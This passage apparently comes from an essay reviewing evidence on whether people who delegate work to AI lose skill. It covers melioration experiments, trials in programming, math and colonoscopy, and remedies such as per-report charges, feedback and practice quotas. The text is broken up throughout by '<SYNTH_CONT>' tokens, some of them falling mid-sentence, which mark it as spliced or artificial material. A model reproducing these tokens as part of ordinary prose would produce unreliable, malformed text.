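Impatience could also explain the difference. To test this, Herrnstein and colleagues ran sessions in which subjects lost a cent with every coin that dropped. The best policy was then to always choose the quicker coin, because this made the coins drop most slowly overall, so impatience would have helped. Subjects did slightly better in these sessions than when they were earning coins, but this difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Impatience seems to have played a small part at most.

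The explicit instructions are the most relevant to AI, because people already have some idea that skills need practice. The 36 subjects were in three groups of 12. One group got no hint. Another read that choosing one option repeatedly might change the speed of both. The third read which option would speed both up and which would slow both down. Nobody in the first group came close to maximizing, while at most one subject in the second and three in the third did.

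The group with the vague hint also got worse with experience. They chose the faster option 58% of the time in the first two thirds of the session and 73% in the last third. In the group with the explicit hint, the share stayed at 40% throughout. Afterwards, some subjects in both groups could state a reasonable rule for maximizing, even though they had chosen wrongly more than a quarter of the time near the end of the session. When asked why they had gone against the instructions, those who gave a clear answer said they hadn't fully believed them, or had stopped believing them because of the payoffs they saw.

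In every condition in the table, one option stays clearly ahead however often the subject has chosen it, which makes melioration easy. When the researchers used curves that crossed, so that the best policy was a mixture, subjects often chose each option about half the time. This was roughly midway between the two predictions and may just mean that they were guessing. Herrnstein and colleagues' explanation is that the gap between the options shrinks as a meliorator approaches her resting point, making it hard to see which is better. If they are right, melioration is most likely when the AI stays clearly ahead however often the person has used it, which is also when melioration leads to total delegation.

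### When people learn to maximize

People do better in some versions of the task, and they can improve. *A re-examination of melioration and rational choice* (Tunney and Shanks, 2002) reports four experiments in which one option had the higher immediate payoff and the other paid more overall. Subjects maximized when the payoffs differed in size but meliorated when they differed in probability. This fits the 1993 experiments, where results were better for amount than for speed, since a person can read the size of a payoff off the screen but has to estimate a probability from many trials. Practice without rewards could also overcome melioration in the harder version.

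According to Stillwell and Tunney (2012), in *Individuals' insight into intrapersonal externalities*, this took around 1,000 trials and regular feedback on how a subject's results compared with the best possible ones. They made the task easier for their own 49 participants by separating the immediate gain from the later penalty. One button always gave ten points and the other five. Each press also used "game units" from a limited supply, and pressing the ten-point button increased the units used per press over the next ten choices. A participant who always chose ten points scored 530 in a session before the units ran out, and one who always chose five scored 750.

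Over eight sessions, the participants moved steadily toward the five-point button. They averaged about 5,000 of a possible 6,120 points. Stillwell and Tunney paid some of them by results and the rest a flat £4, and found no difference in their choices, so low motivation is a poor explanation for the remaining mistakes. The participants who chose well did so without understanding the whole system. They knew that one button usually raised the cost of the next press and the other usually lowered it, but not necessarily that the cost depended on their last ten choices.

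*Melioration behaviour in the Harvard game is reduced by simplifying* (2009), an earlier experiment with the same design, concluded that people meliorate because the payoffs are hard to learn, not because they are impulsive. (This type of task is often called the "Harvard game".) Both explanations could be true. Heyman and Dunn found in 2002 that patients recovering in drug clinics made worse choices in the game than other people did, which could reflect impulsiveness, slower learning or both.

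### Can melioration be rational?

If the payoffs are hard to learn, it may be unfair to call the subjects' choices a mistake. In *Melioration as Rational Choice*, Sims, Neth and colleagues asked what a perfectly rational person would have concluded from the same evidence. Twelve students each made 800 choices between two buttons, either of which could pay two cents. The first button was better in the long run. If a student had pressed it n times in the last ten choices, it paid with probability n/15, and the second button paid with probability 1/3 + n/15. Always pressing the first button pays 67% of the time, compared with 33% for always pressing the second. The students knew that they could win between about $5 and $11, but not how their choices affected the payoffs.

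They chose the better button 46% of the time. Seven of the twelve significantly favored the worse button and three the better one. The group as a whole did not improve significantly over the session.

Sims and colleagues then built a statistical model of a rational learner who doesn't know how many past choices matter, which sequences of choices have the same effect, or how likely each button is to produce a reward in any situation. They gave the model each student's choices and rewards. For about half of the students, the model calculated from the first half of the session that always pressing the worse button was the best policy. For most of the session, its estimates also correlated at between 0.5 and 0.9 with how often the students went on to choose the better button. When the researchers had the model make its own choices, it also chose the worse button more often.

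The way people sample the buttons misleads them. Someone who switches back and forth keeps n at around five, where the worse button pays 67% of the time and the better one 33%, so the worse one looks twice as good. She would have to press the better button about ten times in a row to see its rate rise to 67%. When the learner chose at random, it needed more than 20,000 choices to discover which button was better, which would take a person about 24 hours in the laboratory. Choosing the better button three quarters of the time didn't help, because the occasional press of the worse button then paid off very often. Long runs did help, and a learner that repeated its previous choice three quarters of the time could work out the payoffs in roughly the number of choices that the students had.

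This result depends on how little the learner knows at the start. Sims and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to expect simple relationships, and that someone who guessed that only the *number* of recent choices mattered could learn faster than their model. But a learner given this information still needed several thousand choices to get an accurate picture. They also say their results don't show whether smoking is rational, because many smokers know about the harm.

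Better information would help the analyst if she is a rational learner without enough evidence, but not if she is a pure meliorator. The explicit hint comes closest to testing which type people resemble. It reduced the share of choices going to the faster option from 86% to 40%, which pure melioration can't explain. But nine of the 12 subjects given the hint still failed to maximize. They knew that the faster option would slow everything down, but not that the later loss was twice the immediate gain, so a rational person could still have hesitated. Herrnstein and his coauthors disagreed about whether the result reflected motivation or limits of understanding, and I don't think this experiment can settle the question.

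Some critics think melioration is too imprecise to test properly. Staddon (1992), in *Rationality, melioration and law-of-effect models for choice*, argued that it is poorly defined and a weaker theory than Herrnstein claimed. He thought economic models were better than Herrnstein allowed, and that their real problem is being too flexible, not wrong. For instance, an economist could explain the subjects who kept pressing the faster key by supposing that they valued short waits for their own sake.

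Gallistel, in *Deconstructing law of effect*, points out that the theory doesn't settle the period over which a meliorator averages returns before comparing them. Gallistel calls this a "particularly vexing problem" and adds that no version of the theory captures the details of behavior. The period would matter for delegation too. An analyst who judges her own work by the past year's reports will overrate her skill while it is fading, so she will delegate more slowly than one who looks only at last week's. If the AI does better however much work is delegated, both will eventually delegate everything. But if there is a tipping point, a busy season might push the analyst with the shorter memory past it and not the other.

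The experiments also don't show whether people compare averages or look at the next task. All the coins from a hopper are alike, apart from the effect of recent choices, so both comparisons favor the same option. The experiments test only whether people take account of later effects. That is enough to support the version of the primrose path in which the AI's value depends mainly on the user's skill, but not the version in which the analyst hands over hard reports because the AI does well on easy ones.

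### From coins to AI

In several ways, the analyst has a harder problem than the subjects did. Most of them failed when the relevant history was 50 seconds long, and her skill changes over months or years. No number shows her what a report is worth, and its quality varies for reasons unrelated to her skill, such as the topic or the time she had. Subjects also meliorated more when the options differed in speed than in amount, and saving time is one of AI's most obvious benefits.

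She also gets far fewer chances to learn. At one report every three days, she makes about 120 choices a year. The 1,000 trials that Tunney and Shanks's subjects needed would take her more than eight years, and the 20,000 that the rational learner needed would take over 160. These numbers come from artificial tasks and don't apply directly to her work, but she can't rely on trial and error alone. The AI system would also change many times, so much of what she had learned about it would be out of date.

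The analyst, however, has information that the subjects in these experiments lacked. The subjects had no reason to suspect that pressing one key would slow down the other, whereas most people know from school, sport or music that skills fade without practice. Herrnstein and colleagues pointed out that people also learn about such effects from other people, customs and proverbs, and often see somebody else's bad habit more clearly than their own. The analyst may, for example, have watched a colleague lose the ability to write without AI.

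The subjects with the explicit hint are therefore a better comparison for her than those in the original two-key study. They differed more from one another than the subjects without a hint did. Two of the 12 still meliorated, three came close to maximizing, and the rest were in between. If people who use AI are similar, we should expect analysts with the same job and the same system to differ widely in how much they delegate, rather than all gradually coming to delegate everything.

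But her general belief that practice matters may be closer to the vague hint. She knows that delegation could make her a worse writer, but probably not how much worse, how soon, or whether it will also affect the reports she delegates. The subjects with the vague hint drifted back toward the faster option as they gained experience. The analyst could do the same if the AI's report is better than hers every time she compares them and she never sees the harm from choosing it.

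If she delegates a few reports every week, the share she has recently delegated stays nearly constant, and she sees only which option is better at that share. She would learn more from writing every report herself for a long period, just as the rational learner did from long runs. Even a month might be too short if her skill takes years to recover.

Earlier studies suggest that people meliorate when they learn practical skills. Sims and colleagues cite an argument by Yechiam, Erev and others that novice typists may give up touch-typing because looking at the keys works better at first. They also cite a finding by Gray and Fu that small differences in the effort of getting information can lead people to act efficiently at each step but not overall. Both cases resemble delegation more than the coin tasks do, because the person gives up a slower method that would have served her better in the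 long run.

An announced, well-paid test without AI could show whether people plan ahead and how much of the problem is ignorance of skill loss. Researchers could have people repeat a writing or programming task over several weeks, with an AI system available until the test. They could vary how much the test pays and tell a random half of the participants how much skill earlier users had lost. Paying all the money at the end would ensure that nobody could get paid sooner by delegating. If ignorance is the main problem, the informed participants would delegate less than the others, and the difference would grow with the final payment.

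## Do own skill and the value of AI fall as delegation rises?

Total delegation is most dangerous when lost practice worsens both the reports the analyst writes herself and those she delegates to AI. Researchers have studied how lost practice affects people's own work much more than how it affects the work they delegate.

In the model, a newcomer and an expert who keep delegating the same share of their work end up with the same skill. In reality, an expert who stops practicing may keep much of what she knew, so she could remain more skilled than a newcomer who delegated from her first day and never learned it. Most of the randomized trials are of newcomers, so we can't infer from those trials how much skill an expert would lose.

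### Skill that people never acquire

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a Python library none of them had used before. A random half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution on request. Everyone had 35 minutes, was told to work as fast as possible, and then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower, a gap the paper reports as 17%. They weren't significantly faster on average, partly because some of them spent up to 11 minutes asking the assistant questions.

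The gap was widest on questions about debugging. The programmers without AI ran into more errors, and Shen and Tamkin think these programmers learned by fixing them. Programmers also need debugging skills to check code that AI has written. Delegation might therefore lower the value of the work a programmer delegates as well as the work she does herself, though the trial didn't test that.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings of the AI group and sorted people by how they had used the assistant.

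| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write all the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it debug or check code again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

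People who delegated everything finished two and a half minutes sooner than those who asked only about concepts, but scored 26 percentage points lower. The groups were tiny, however, and people chose their own approach, so the better learners may have asked better questions. The AI group also rated their own learning lower than the group without AI did, so they seem to have noticed at least part of the loss. A pure meliorator could notice it too without changing her behavior.

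*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) summarizes several trials with students that point the same way. In one, Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied about a thousand high school math students. Students who practiced with a standard GPT-4 chat did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. A student who judged the chat by her practice scores would have kept using it. Another group used a version that gave hints instead of solutions. They scored 127% higher in practice than students without AI, and their exam scores were not detectably lower.

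Liu and colleagues (2026) found that AI help reduced later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations across trials with 1,222 participants. The drop was mainly among people who asked for solutions rather than hints. Barcaui (2025) gave 120 students a surprise test after 45 days. Those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied without one.

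All of these trials lasted a few months at most. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. The site doesn't record AI use, so Yao inferred it from signs such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick retries after a failure. Some of the users had reached one of two international contests that supervise competitors in person and ban AI.

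Among users who had not, those whose traces of AI were one standard deviation stronger after ChatGPT's release gained about 18 fewer rating points, or 6% of the average gain. The association was small and not significant for those who began before 2019, and strongest for those who began after mid-2021, when AI coding tools were already available. This pattern is better explained by newer users never developing the skill than by users losing it, since those who began before 2019 had just as much time to get rusty.

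Among users who had reached the supervised contests, stronger traces didn't predict significantly smaller rating gains. In one of those contests, competitors from the AI era whose practice had shifted most toward these traces tended to score higher, but the sample was only 67 people and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.055). Yao attributes this to the qualifying rounds, which also ban AI and so keep out people who let AI do their practice for them. The remaining competitors may use it to practice more effectively.

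The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence from the trials. The traces didn't shift when GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT came out, so they may partly reflect something other than AI. Competitors could also use AI during the ordinary contests that determine ratings. Even taken at face value, a 6% smaller gain is far milder than the analyst's decline from 10 to 0.

### Skill that people lose

The best-known evidence on experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for growths that could become cancer, such as adenomas. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence that performance without AI declines after exposure to it. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in four Polish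 centers performed without AI in the three months before and after the software arrived. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

That is a relative fall of about 21%, large enough to matter for patients. But the comparison wasn't randomized, and according to the review, a different mix of patients, the season or an existing trend could explain some of the fall.

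The fall was also surprisingly fast if the doctors were forgetting a skill. At the rate of 0.3 per year that Caosun and Aral use in their examples, if a person delegated everything, her skill over the first three months would average less than 4% below its starting level. An average drop of 21% would require a rate of about 2 per year, and an even higher one for these doctors, who still did some procedures unaided. Detection skill may fade that fast, but it seems more likely that the doctors came to expect the software's marks and searched less carefully without them. That would fit an experiment by Troya and colleagues, which found that people's eyes traveled less over the screen when the software was on.

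The Polish doctors never stopped examining patients, so an expert who stopped altogether could lose more than 21%. If 21% were the most she could lose, total delegation would be only a modest danger to her. On the analyst's scale, c (the points out of 10 that she loses under total delegation) would be about 2, and total delegation would be worse than no delegation only for k between 10 and 12.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimeters.

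| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's unaided detection changed significantly between the first phase and the last. The less experienced doctors' apparent gain disappears when the analysis accounts for which doctor performed each examination. Pedersen and colleagues also compared each doctor's first and last phases. Six doctors got worse, two stayed level and five improved, and each group had some who got worse and some who improved.

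These results can't rule out a loss. The range of uncertainty for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to roughly 23%, almost as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors were about 17 months further into the study by the last phase, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill.

Evidence from other professions is thinner. Caosun and Aral cite a year-long study of cancer specialists by Ehsan and colleagues (2026), in which AI support first made the specialists more productive and then gradually dulled their judgment, an effect the researchers called "intuition rust". The analyst's situation is similar, since the specialists were also experienced and their loss built up after an early gain. Placing this result on the S(x) curve would require knowing the specialists' unaided accuracy at different levels of AI use.

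*Deskilling and upskilling with AI systems* (Crowston and Bolici, 2025) describes an older case, studied by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, in which a company's accountants had relied on automated software for so long that they could no longer carry out one accounting process without it. The loss caused serious disruption when a less automated system replaced the software. A company can evidently lose a skill entirely and do well enough until it needs the skill again.

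### How fast skill returns

Pedersen and colleagues offer a possible reason for the difference between Poland and Norway. The Polish doctors were still using AI with other patients when their unaided detection fell, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it by the final measurements. The loss may therefore disappear some time after people stop using AI.

The Norwegian data can't confirm this conjecture. Nobody measured those doctors' performance without AI during the phase when they used it, so they may have had no loss to recover from. None of the studies here measured both a loss and a later recovery in the same people.

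How quickly a skill recovers probably depends a great deal on why it was lost. A doctor who has only stopped scanning the corners of the screen could start again within days, while an analyst who has forgotten how to build an argument from a set of accounts may need months of practice. The models in earlier sections mostly assume that skill returns as fast as it fades, and none of these studies tests that assumption.

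### AI that teaches its users

In some trials, using AI improved people's later performance without it. Fan, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave some of their 211 participants an AI assistant and found that it raised scores on a supervised, unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. People who had asked the assistant to explain concepts gained most, while those who had used it to generate text lost their advantage once they no longer had the assistant. Kumar and colleagues (2026) had AI assess and guide people's attempts at empathic communication, and the 968 participants' skill improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures.

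Yao also describes two workplace studies. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that call-center workers who had used an AI assistant handled chats faster when it was down than they had before they got it. Autor and colleagues (2026) gave patent lawyers AI for three months, then a task to do without it. Senior lawyers outperformed colleagues who had never had AI. Junior lawyers did no better on average, but more of them did either well or badly, as though some had learned from AI and others had used it in place of practice.

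These results contradict any claim that using AI always reduces people's skill. They fit the model fairly well, because x is the share of tasks a person hands over, not how often she uses AI. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) found that chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. A player who trains against a computer still has to find her own moves. Similarly, if the analyst writes every report herself and asks AI to criticize her drafts, x is zero.

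The theory could become impossible to refute, though. If we call it delegation only when the user loses skill, then delegation will reduce skill by definition. Researchers would need to decide in advance which work counts as delegated, for instance by recording who planned a report, who wrote it and who checked the figures.

Fan makes a related distinction between the help a system offers and the thinking a person still does. In the trials Fan reviewed, researchers randomized the help but never the thinking. The two can differ, because people can copy from a system meant for hints or carefully study a solution they didn't write. It is therefore plausible, but not established, that skill depends on how much of the thinking people do themselves. Many of the studies are also small. In a review of 56 of them that Fan cites, only 21% had enough participants to meet a minimum standard of statistical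 power.

### Does a delegated task depend on the user's skill?

Several well-known studies found that AI helps novices more than experts. Crowston and Bolici review some of them, including a study of 5,179 customer support agents by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. In that study, an AI assistant increased how many problems agents solved per hour by 14% overall and by 34% among novice and less skilled agents, while the most experienced gained little.

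These studies measure the gain from AI, which corresponds to the AI's lead, A(x) − S(x), so they don't show that the value of AI is independent of the user's skill. A novice can gain more than an expert and still produce worse work with AI. Suppose a delegated report is worth 5 plus half the value of the user's own report. A novice whose own reports are worth 4 gets 7 from delegating, and an expert whose own reports are worth 8 gets 9. The novice gains 3 and the expert only 1, but the expert's delegated reports are better, and they would get worse if she lost her skill.

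Caosun and Aral's β, the amount that a point of skill adds to a delegated task, is 0.5 here and was 1 in the analyst's running example. If novices gain more, β is below 1, but it could be 0.9 or 0. Suppose a delegated report is worth k + βS(x) − 10x, with S(x) = 10 − 10x as before. A meliorator who compares averages delegates everything once k exceeds 10, whatever β is, and one who looks at the next task does so from k = 20. But β determines when delegating everything is a mistake.

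| β | A mixture is best | Total delegation is a mistake if she compares averages | Total delegation is a mistake if she looks at the next task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | k from 10 to 20 | Never |
| 0.5 | k from 15 to 25 | k from 10 to 25 | k from 20 to 25 |
| 1 | k from 10 to 30 | k from 10 to 30 | k from 20 to 30 |

If β is 0 and the analyst considers the next task, she never delegates everything by mistake. Much of the case against total delegation therefore depends on β, which few studies measure.

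The available results differ by task. Noy and Zhang (2023) gave writing tasks to 453 professionals, most of whom used ChatGPT's text with little or no editing, so their skill can't have added much after the first prompt. Campero and colleagues (2022) had 50 non-programmers use AI to reproduce a web page, and 95% finished in about the time professional programmers took. For these tasks, β may be close to 0.

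In other studies, skilled people gained more from AI, which implies a β above 1. Wang and colleagues (2023) studied workers who assign billing codes to medical records. AI made the experienced ones especially productive because they could tell more quickly whether a suggested code was right. Shen and Tamkin cite a trial by Otis and colleagues (2024) in which business advice from GPT-4 improved results for the more successful small business owners in Kenya and worsened them for the less successful.

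Crowston and Bolici suggest that the value of skill depends on how much a person has to do to provide the system's input, evaluate its output and edit that output. The support agents' assistant took its input directly from the customer's chat, and the agents didn't edit the documents it suggested. The analyst has to do all three, so her β is probably higher than theirs.

The type of AI tool may also matter. According to Caosun and Aral, Sarkar (2026) found that experienced developers using AI agents, which carry out longer pieces of work on their own, got results closer to what they wanted and accepted more suggestions than less experienced developers did. With autocompletion, the less experienced developers accepted more. Acceptance is a poor measure of quality, but these findings suggest that the user's skill can still matter with more autonomous tools.

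All of these studies compare different people, so they don't show that delegated work gets worse as one person's skill fades. An analyst who hasn't written a report for two years isn't the same as someone who never could. She may still know what a good report looks like and be able to ask for one.

Delegated work could also get worse while her skill is intact, because she stops checking it. Caosun and Aral cite earlier research on workplace software, in which people examined the output carefully at first but accepted it passively once they knew the system. Yao cites a study of recruiters who disengaged and deferred to a high-quality AI tool. Wrong advice from AI can also mislead skilled people. Jussupow and colleagues (2021) found that it caused more wrong diagnoses than no advice among both experienced radiologists and novice physicians.

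### Do people hand over the easiest tasks first?

The other possible reason for the value of AI to fall is the order in which people delegate tasks. Caosun and Aral assume that people delegate the easiest tasks first, but offer no evidence for this. The assumption is reasonable for an analyst who knows both her work and her AI system well.

Some evidence suggests that people don't start by delegating the tasks AI does best. Yao cites Fügener and colleagues (2022), who found that people delegate knowledge work to AI poorly because they misjudge what they themselves know. Students also don't seem to start with the simplest work. Fan reports an analysis by Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, of 574,740 student conversations. Students most often handed over tasks near the top of a standard scale of thinking skills, with 39.8% of the conversations classed as creating and 30.2% as analyzing.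 But this is only weak evidence about which tasks AI does well, because writing an essay may be hard for a student and easy for AI.

If the analyst delegates in no particular order, only a loss of skill or care can make the average delegated report worse. Leaving care aside, a delegated report is worth k + βS(x), where S(x) is her skill. This value falls from k + 10β to k as her skill falls from 10 to 0. She starts to delegate if k is above 10(1 − β), and she ends up worse off than without AI if k is below 10. With β = 0.5, both conditions hold for k between 5 and 10.

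A mixture can be the best allocation in this case only if β is above 1. Otherwise she should delegate everything or nothing. So if task order plays no role, the argument for a lasting mixture depends on findings like those for medical coding and the Kenyan businesses, where skilled people gained more from AI than unskilled people.

### Do the same people delegate more over time?

A primrose path also requires people to keep increasing the share they delegate. Fan reports that people handed over a task in about 43% of over four million conversations with Claude, and worked with Claude on the task in the other 57%. The most common pattern, in about a third of conversations, was someone giving an instruction and receiving a result.

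We can't calculate x from these figures. Its denominator is all of a person's tasks of one kind, including those she does without opening an AI system, which usage logs don't contain. A programmer who delegates in every conversation may have only one conversation a week. The figures also describe conversations at a given time, so a rise in the proportion of delegation could mean that the same people are delegating more, or that new users have arrived who always delegated a lot.

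In Yao's data, practice on Codeforces showed more signs of AI use over the years, but established users didn't change how they practiced when ChatGPT came out. The shift came from new people joining the site. This counts against the idea that the same individuals gradually come to rely more on AI, at least in a hobby where people practice to improve.

Shen and Tamkin saw four people start by asking the AI one or two questions and then hand over all their coding to it. They may have been sliding into delegation or just running out of time.

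Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a few percent before February 2025. A primrose path would produce such a rise, but programmers who maximize would also delegate most of their code if k were high enough. The figure is self-reported and covers code, not tasks. A programmer whose AI writes 80% of her code may still design the system and review every change, and the figure doesn't measure how well she would program alone.

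### Measuring where a task belongs

Researchers can't place a task in one of the model's regimes from the share delegated alone. Some published studies come close to measuring individual points on the two curves.

| Quantity | Measurement that would give it | Closest published result |
|---|---|---|
| Own value in full practice, S(0) | Unaided work by people who don't delegate | Control groups in the trials |
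| Own value at a higher share, S(x) | Unaided work by people who have delegated that share for a long time | Polish colonoscopies, with the share unknown |
| AI value at total delegation, A(1) | Delegated work by people without the skill | Campero and colleagues' non-programmers |
| Effect of skill on delegated work, β | Delegated work by experts and novices with the same system | Wang and colleagues' medical coders |

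The first and third rows are enough to tell whether total delegation is better than none. If unskilled people using AI get results as good as practiced people working alone, then A(1) is at least S(0), which means k is at least 20 in the running example. Campero and colleagues' web page task may be an example, judging by speed alone. We would need to know how both curves slope to tell whether partial delegation would be better still.

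As AI systems improve, k rises for any given task because the user has to contribute less to get a good result. A task can then move from the range where total delegation is harmful to the range where it is best. Meanwhile, harder tasks that nobody would have delegated before become worth delegating, and they may enter the harmful range. If skill also makes more difference with more autonomous tools, β rises along with k, and total delegation remains a mistake up to a higher k. Most published results are for older systems, such as GPT-4 (Bastani and colleagues) and GPT-4o (Shen and Tamkin).

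None of these studies traces both curves for the same people. Fan's review explains much of the reason. Usage logs cover millions of conversations but don't test what people can do alone, while experiments that do test this rarely have more than about a thousand participants. None of the studies of general-purpose AI assistants in the review links people's usage records to their later unaided performance at a meaningful scale.

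The tasks that people choose to do themselves are also a misleading sample. If the analyst keeps the hardest reports, her work will look worse than it would on an average report, and the AI's will look better. Huang and Vishnoi therefore recommend giving people randomly chosen tasks to do without AI. Similarly, the AI's average performance on the reports she delegates is a poor guide to how well it would do on the ones she keeps.

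It is also hard to make people stick to an assigned share of delegation. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of the participants who weren't supposed to use AI used it anyway, and in the next pilot a quarter still did despite explicit warnings. And if skill takes years to settle at a new level, the AI system will have changed several times before researchers can measure that level.

Colonoscopy might be the easiest place to test this. Doctors can turn the software on for one patient and off for the next, and Norway already keeps a national register of results. A hospital could randomly assign doctors to use AI for none, half or nearly all of their patients over a year, and choose those patients at random. Each group's detection rates with and without AI would then give one point on each curve. Turning the software off for everyone afterwards would show how quickly any lost skill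 came back.

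## Ways to keep a mixed allocation

At k = 15, an analyst who delegates every report gets 5 per report, but she could get 10.625 by delegating only a quarter of them. The remedy depends on why she delegates so much. She may need information, a way to limit her own access in advance, or a manager with different incentives. If she is a meliorator, who picks whichever option is better today, none of these is enough, and the comparison she makes between the options has to change.

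### A charge on each delegated report

The textbook remedy for factory smoke is a tax equal to the harm, and the same idea works for harm a person does to herself. When the analyst delegates a quarter of her reports, the internality is −12.5. If she has to pay 12.5 for each report she delegates, a delegated report at that share is worth 20 − 12.5 = 7.5 to her, the same as one she writes herself, so she has no reason to change. The balance is also stable. If she drifts up to one half, a delegated report is worth 2.5 after the charge and one of her own is worth 5, so she delegates less. If she drops to a tenth, a delegated report is worth 10.5 and one of her own is worth 9, so she delegates more.

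This is a steep charge, since a report she writes in full practice is worth only 10. But the AI still leads by 5 at total delegation, so somebody who underrates its appeal and sets the charge below 5 will see no change. A charge of 7.5 reduces her delegation only to 75%.

If she loses the money she is charged for delegating, she ends up with 7.5 per report, less than the 10 she had without AI. Somebody therefore has to return the money as a fixed sum that doesn't depend on what she delegates, which an employer could do. A forced wait or an extra form to fill in is a poor way to keep a mixture because nobody can return the lost time. At k = 15, her net value under that approach is highest when the nuisance is bad enough to stop her delegating altogether.

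An analyst who looks at the next task needs a charge of only 10 in this example, for every k from 10 to 30, because she already keeps the reports that the AI does badly and the charge has to cover only the lost skill. If we don't know which comparison an analyst makes, it is safer to charge too much. A charge of 12.5 makes the analyst who looks at the next task delegate an eighth of her reports, for an overall value of 10.47, whereas a charge of 10 lets an analyst who compares averages delegate half, for a value of 10.

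Evidence on whether charging for AI help changes people's behavior is limited. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, paid 124 people to solve puzzles that involved putting six objects in order, with one point for each solved puzzle. In the middle phase, some participants could ask a simulated AI where one object belonged, at a randomly assigned charge of 0.1 or 0.18 points per request. Five positions reveal the whole solution, so someone who requested all five kept at most half a point at the low charge and a tenth of a point at the high one. People made 6.67 requests on average at the low charge and 3.33 at the high charge, but the evidence for this difference is weak (one-sided p < 0.10). Later, without AI, the low-charge group was about as accurate as the high-charge group but slower, at 112 seconds per puzzle against 87.

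A larger experiment found no such effect. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) had 704 people practice fraction arithmetic and then take a test without AI. Most had an assistant that gave complete answers only on request. Some of them earned 10 points for a correct answer if they had used no AI or only general guidance, 5 if they had used an intermediate result and 1 if they had asked for the complete answer. The researchers found no evidence that this scoring changed how often people asked for complete answers or how well they did on the test.

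### Telling people what they are losing

Maier and colleagues also gave some participants feedback between exercises on how much help they had asked for so far and what this implied for their skill. The feedback roughly halved the odds that they asked for a complete answer (odds ratio 0.47) and improved their test results (odds ratio 1.51). With feedback, someone who would otherwise ask for the complete answer half the time would ask for it about 32% of the time.

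Caosun and Aral write that knowing about skill loss doesn't prevent it, because a fully informed person may still accept it. Both findings can be right. The people in the experiment were practicing for an upcoming test, so the skill mattered to them, and many apparently hadn't noticed what they were giving up. An employee whose promotion depends on this quarter's output may read the same message and keep delegating.

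The feedback was also repeated and described each person's own behavior. In the coin experiments, people got a hint only once, at the start, and those given the vague hint drifted back toward the faster option. Repeated feedback may therefore work better than a warning, but the experiment was too short to show whether people would still read the feedback after six months.

### Practice quotas

A quota directly sets the share of work delegated to AI. An analyst who produces 120 reports a year could let AI write at most 30 of them. She will be tempted to exceed the limit, since delegated reports still look much better than her own, but she could have software enforce it.

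The quota should leave her free to choose which reports to delegate. Suppose her office instead allows AI only on certain days, so that the quarter she delegates is a random sample of her reports. The average delegated report is then much harder for the AI, and her overall value is 8.75, which is less than she would get with no AI.

Some tasks also teach more than others. In *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps*, a low-skilled worker gives up 5 points of immediate reward whether she does a training task or a repeated task by hand, but the training task gives her a 30% chance of becoming skilled and the repeated one only 5%. If a quota counts all tasks equally, she could fill it with the ones that teach her least.

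*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, would have the delegation system assign practice. The system would occasionally give people tasks it would otherwise have sent to AI, to maintain their skill and their ability to judge AI output. It would also track the progress of junior staff, assign them tasks at the edge of their ability, and withdraw the AI's help as they improved. The meliorator needs the choice taken away from her, and this system would do that. Tomašev and colleagues haven't tested it.

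They describe the loss as "minor inefficiencies", but whether occasional practice is enough depends on how fast people forget compared with how fast they learn. At k = 15, an analyst who goes from delegating everything to writing one report in 20 raises her overall value from 5 to about 5.7, a small part of what she could gain. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, a person who does a tenth of her tasks keeps 10% of full skill in the long run if the decay rate Δ is 1, but 53% if it is 0.1.

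Some professions already have practice rules. According to *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), an aviation regulator encouraged practice without measuring it, while rules for nuclear reactors require both practice and periodic tests. The tests matter because a person can practice without benefiting much. *AI as Teammate* (2026), on medical training, says that when people lose a skill they once had, restoring the lost practice is the most straightforward remedy in principle. To test whether restoring practice works, *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* proposes introducing an AI checking tool to teams in random order and separately randomizing which people get extra training.

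### If the AI is better than expected

A quota of a quarter is right for k = 15. If k is actually 30, the quota gives the analyst 14.375 per report, while total delegation would give her 20. The next table compares the quota with a charge of 12.5 that she gets back as a fixed sum. She chooses by comparing averages, and both rules stay the same when k changes.

| True k | Best overall value | At most 25% delegated | Charge of 12.5 |
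|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 8.125 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.375 | 10 |
| 15 | 10.625 | 10.625 | 10.625 |
| 20 | 12.5 | 11.875 | 11.875 |
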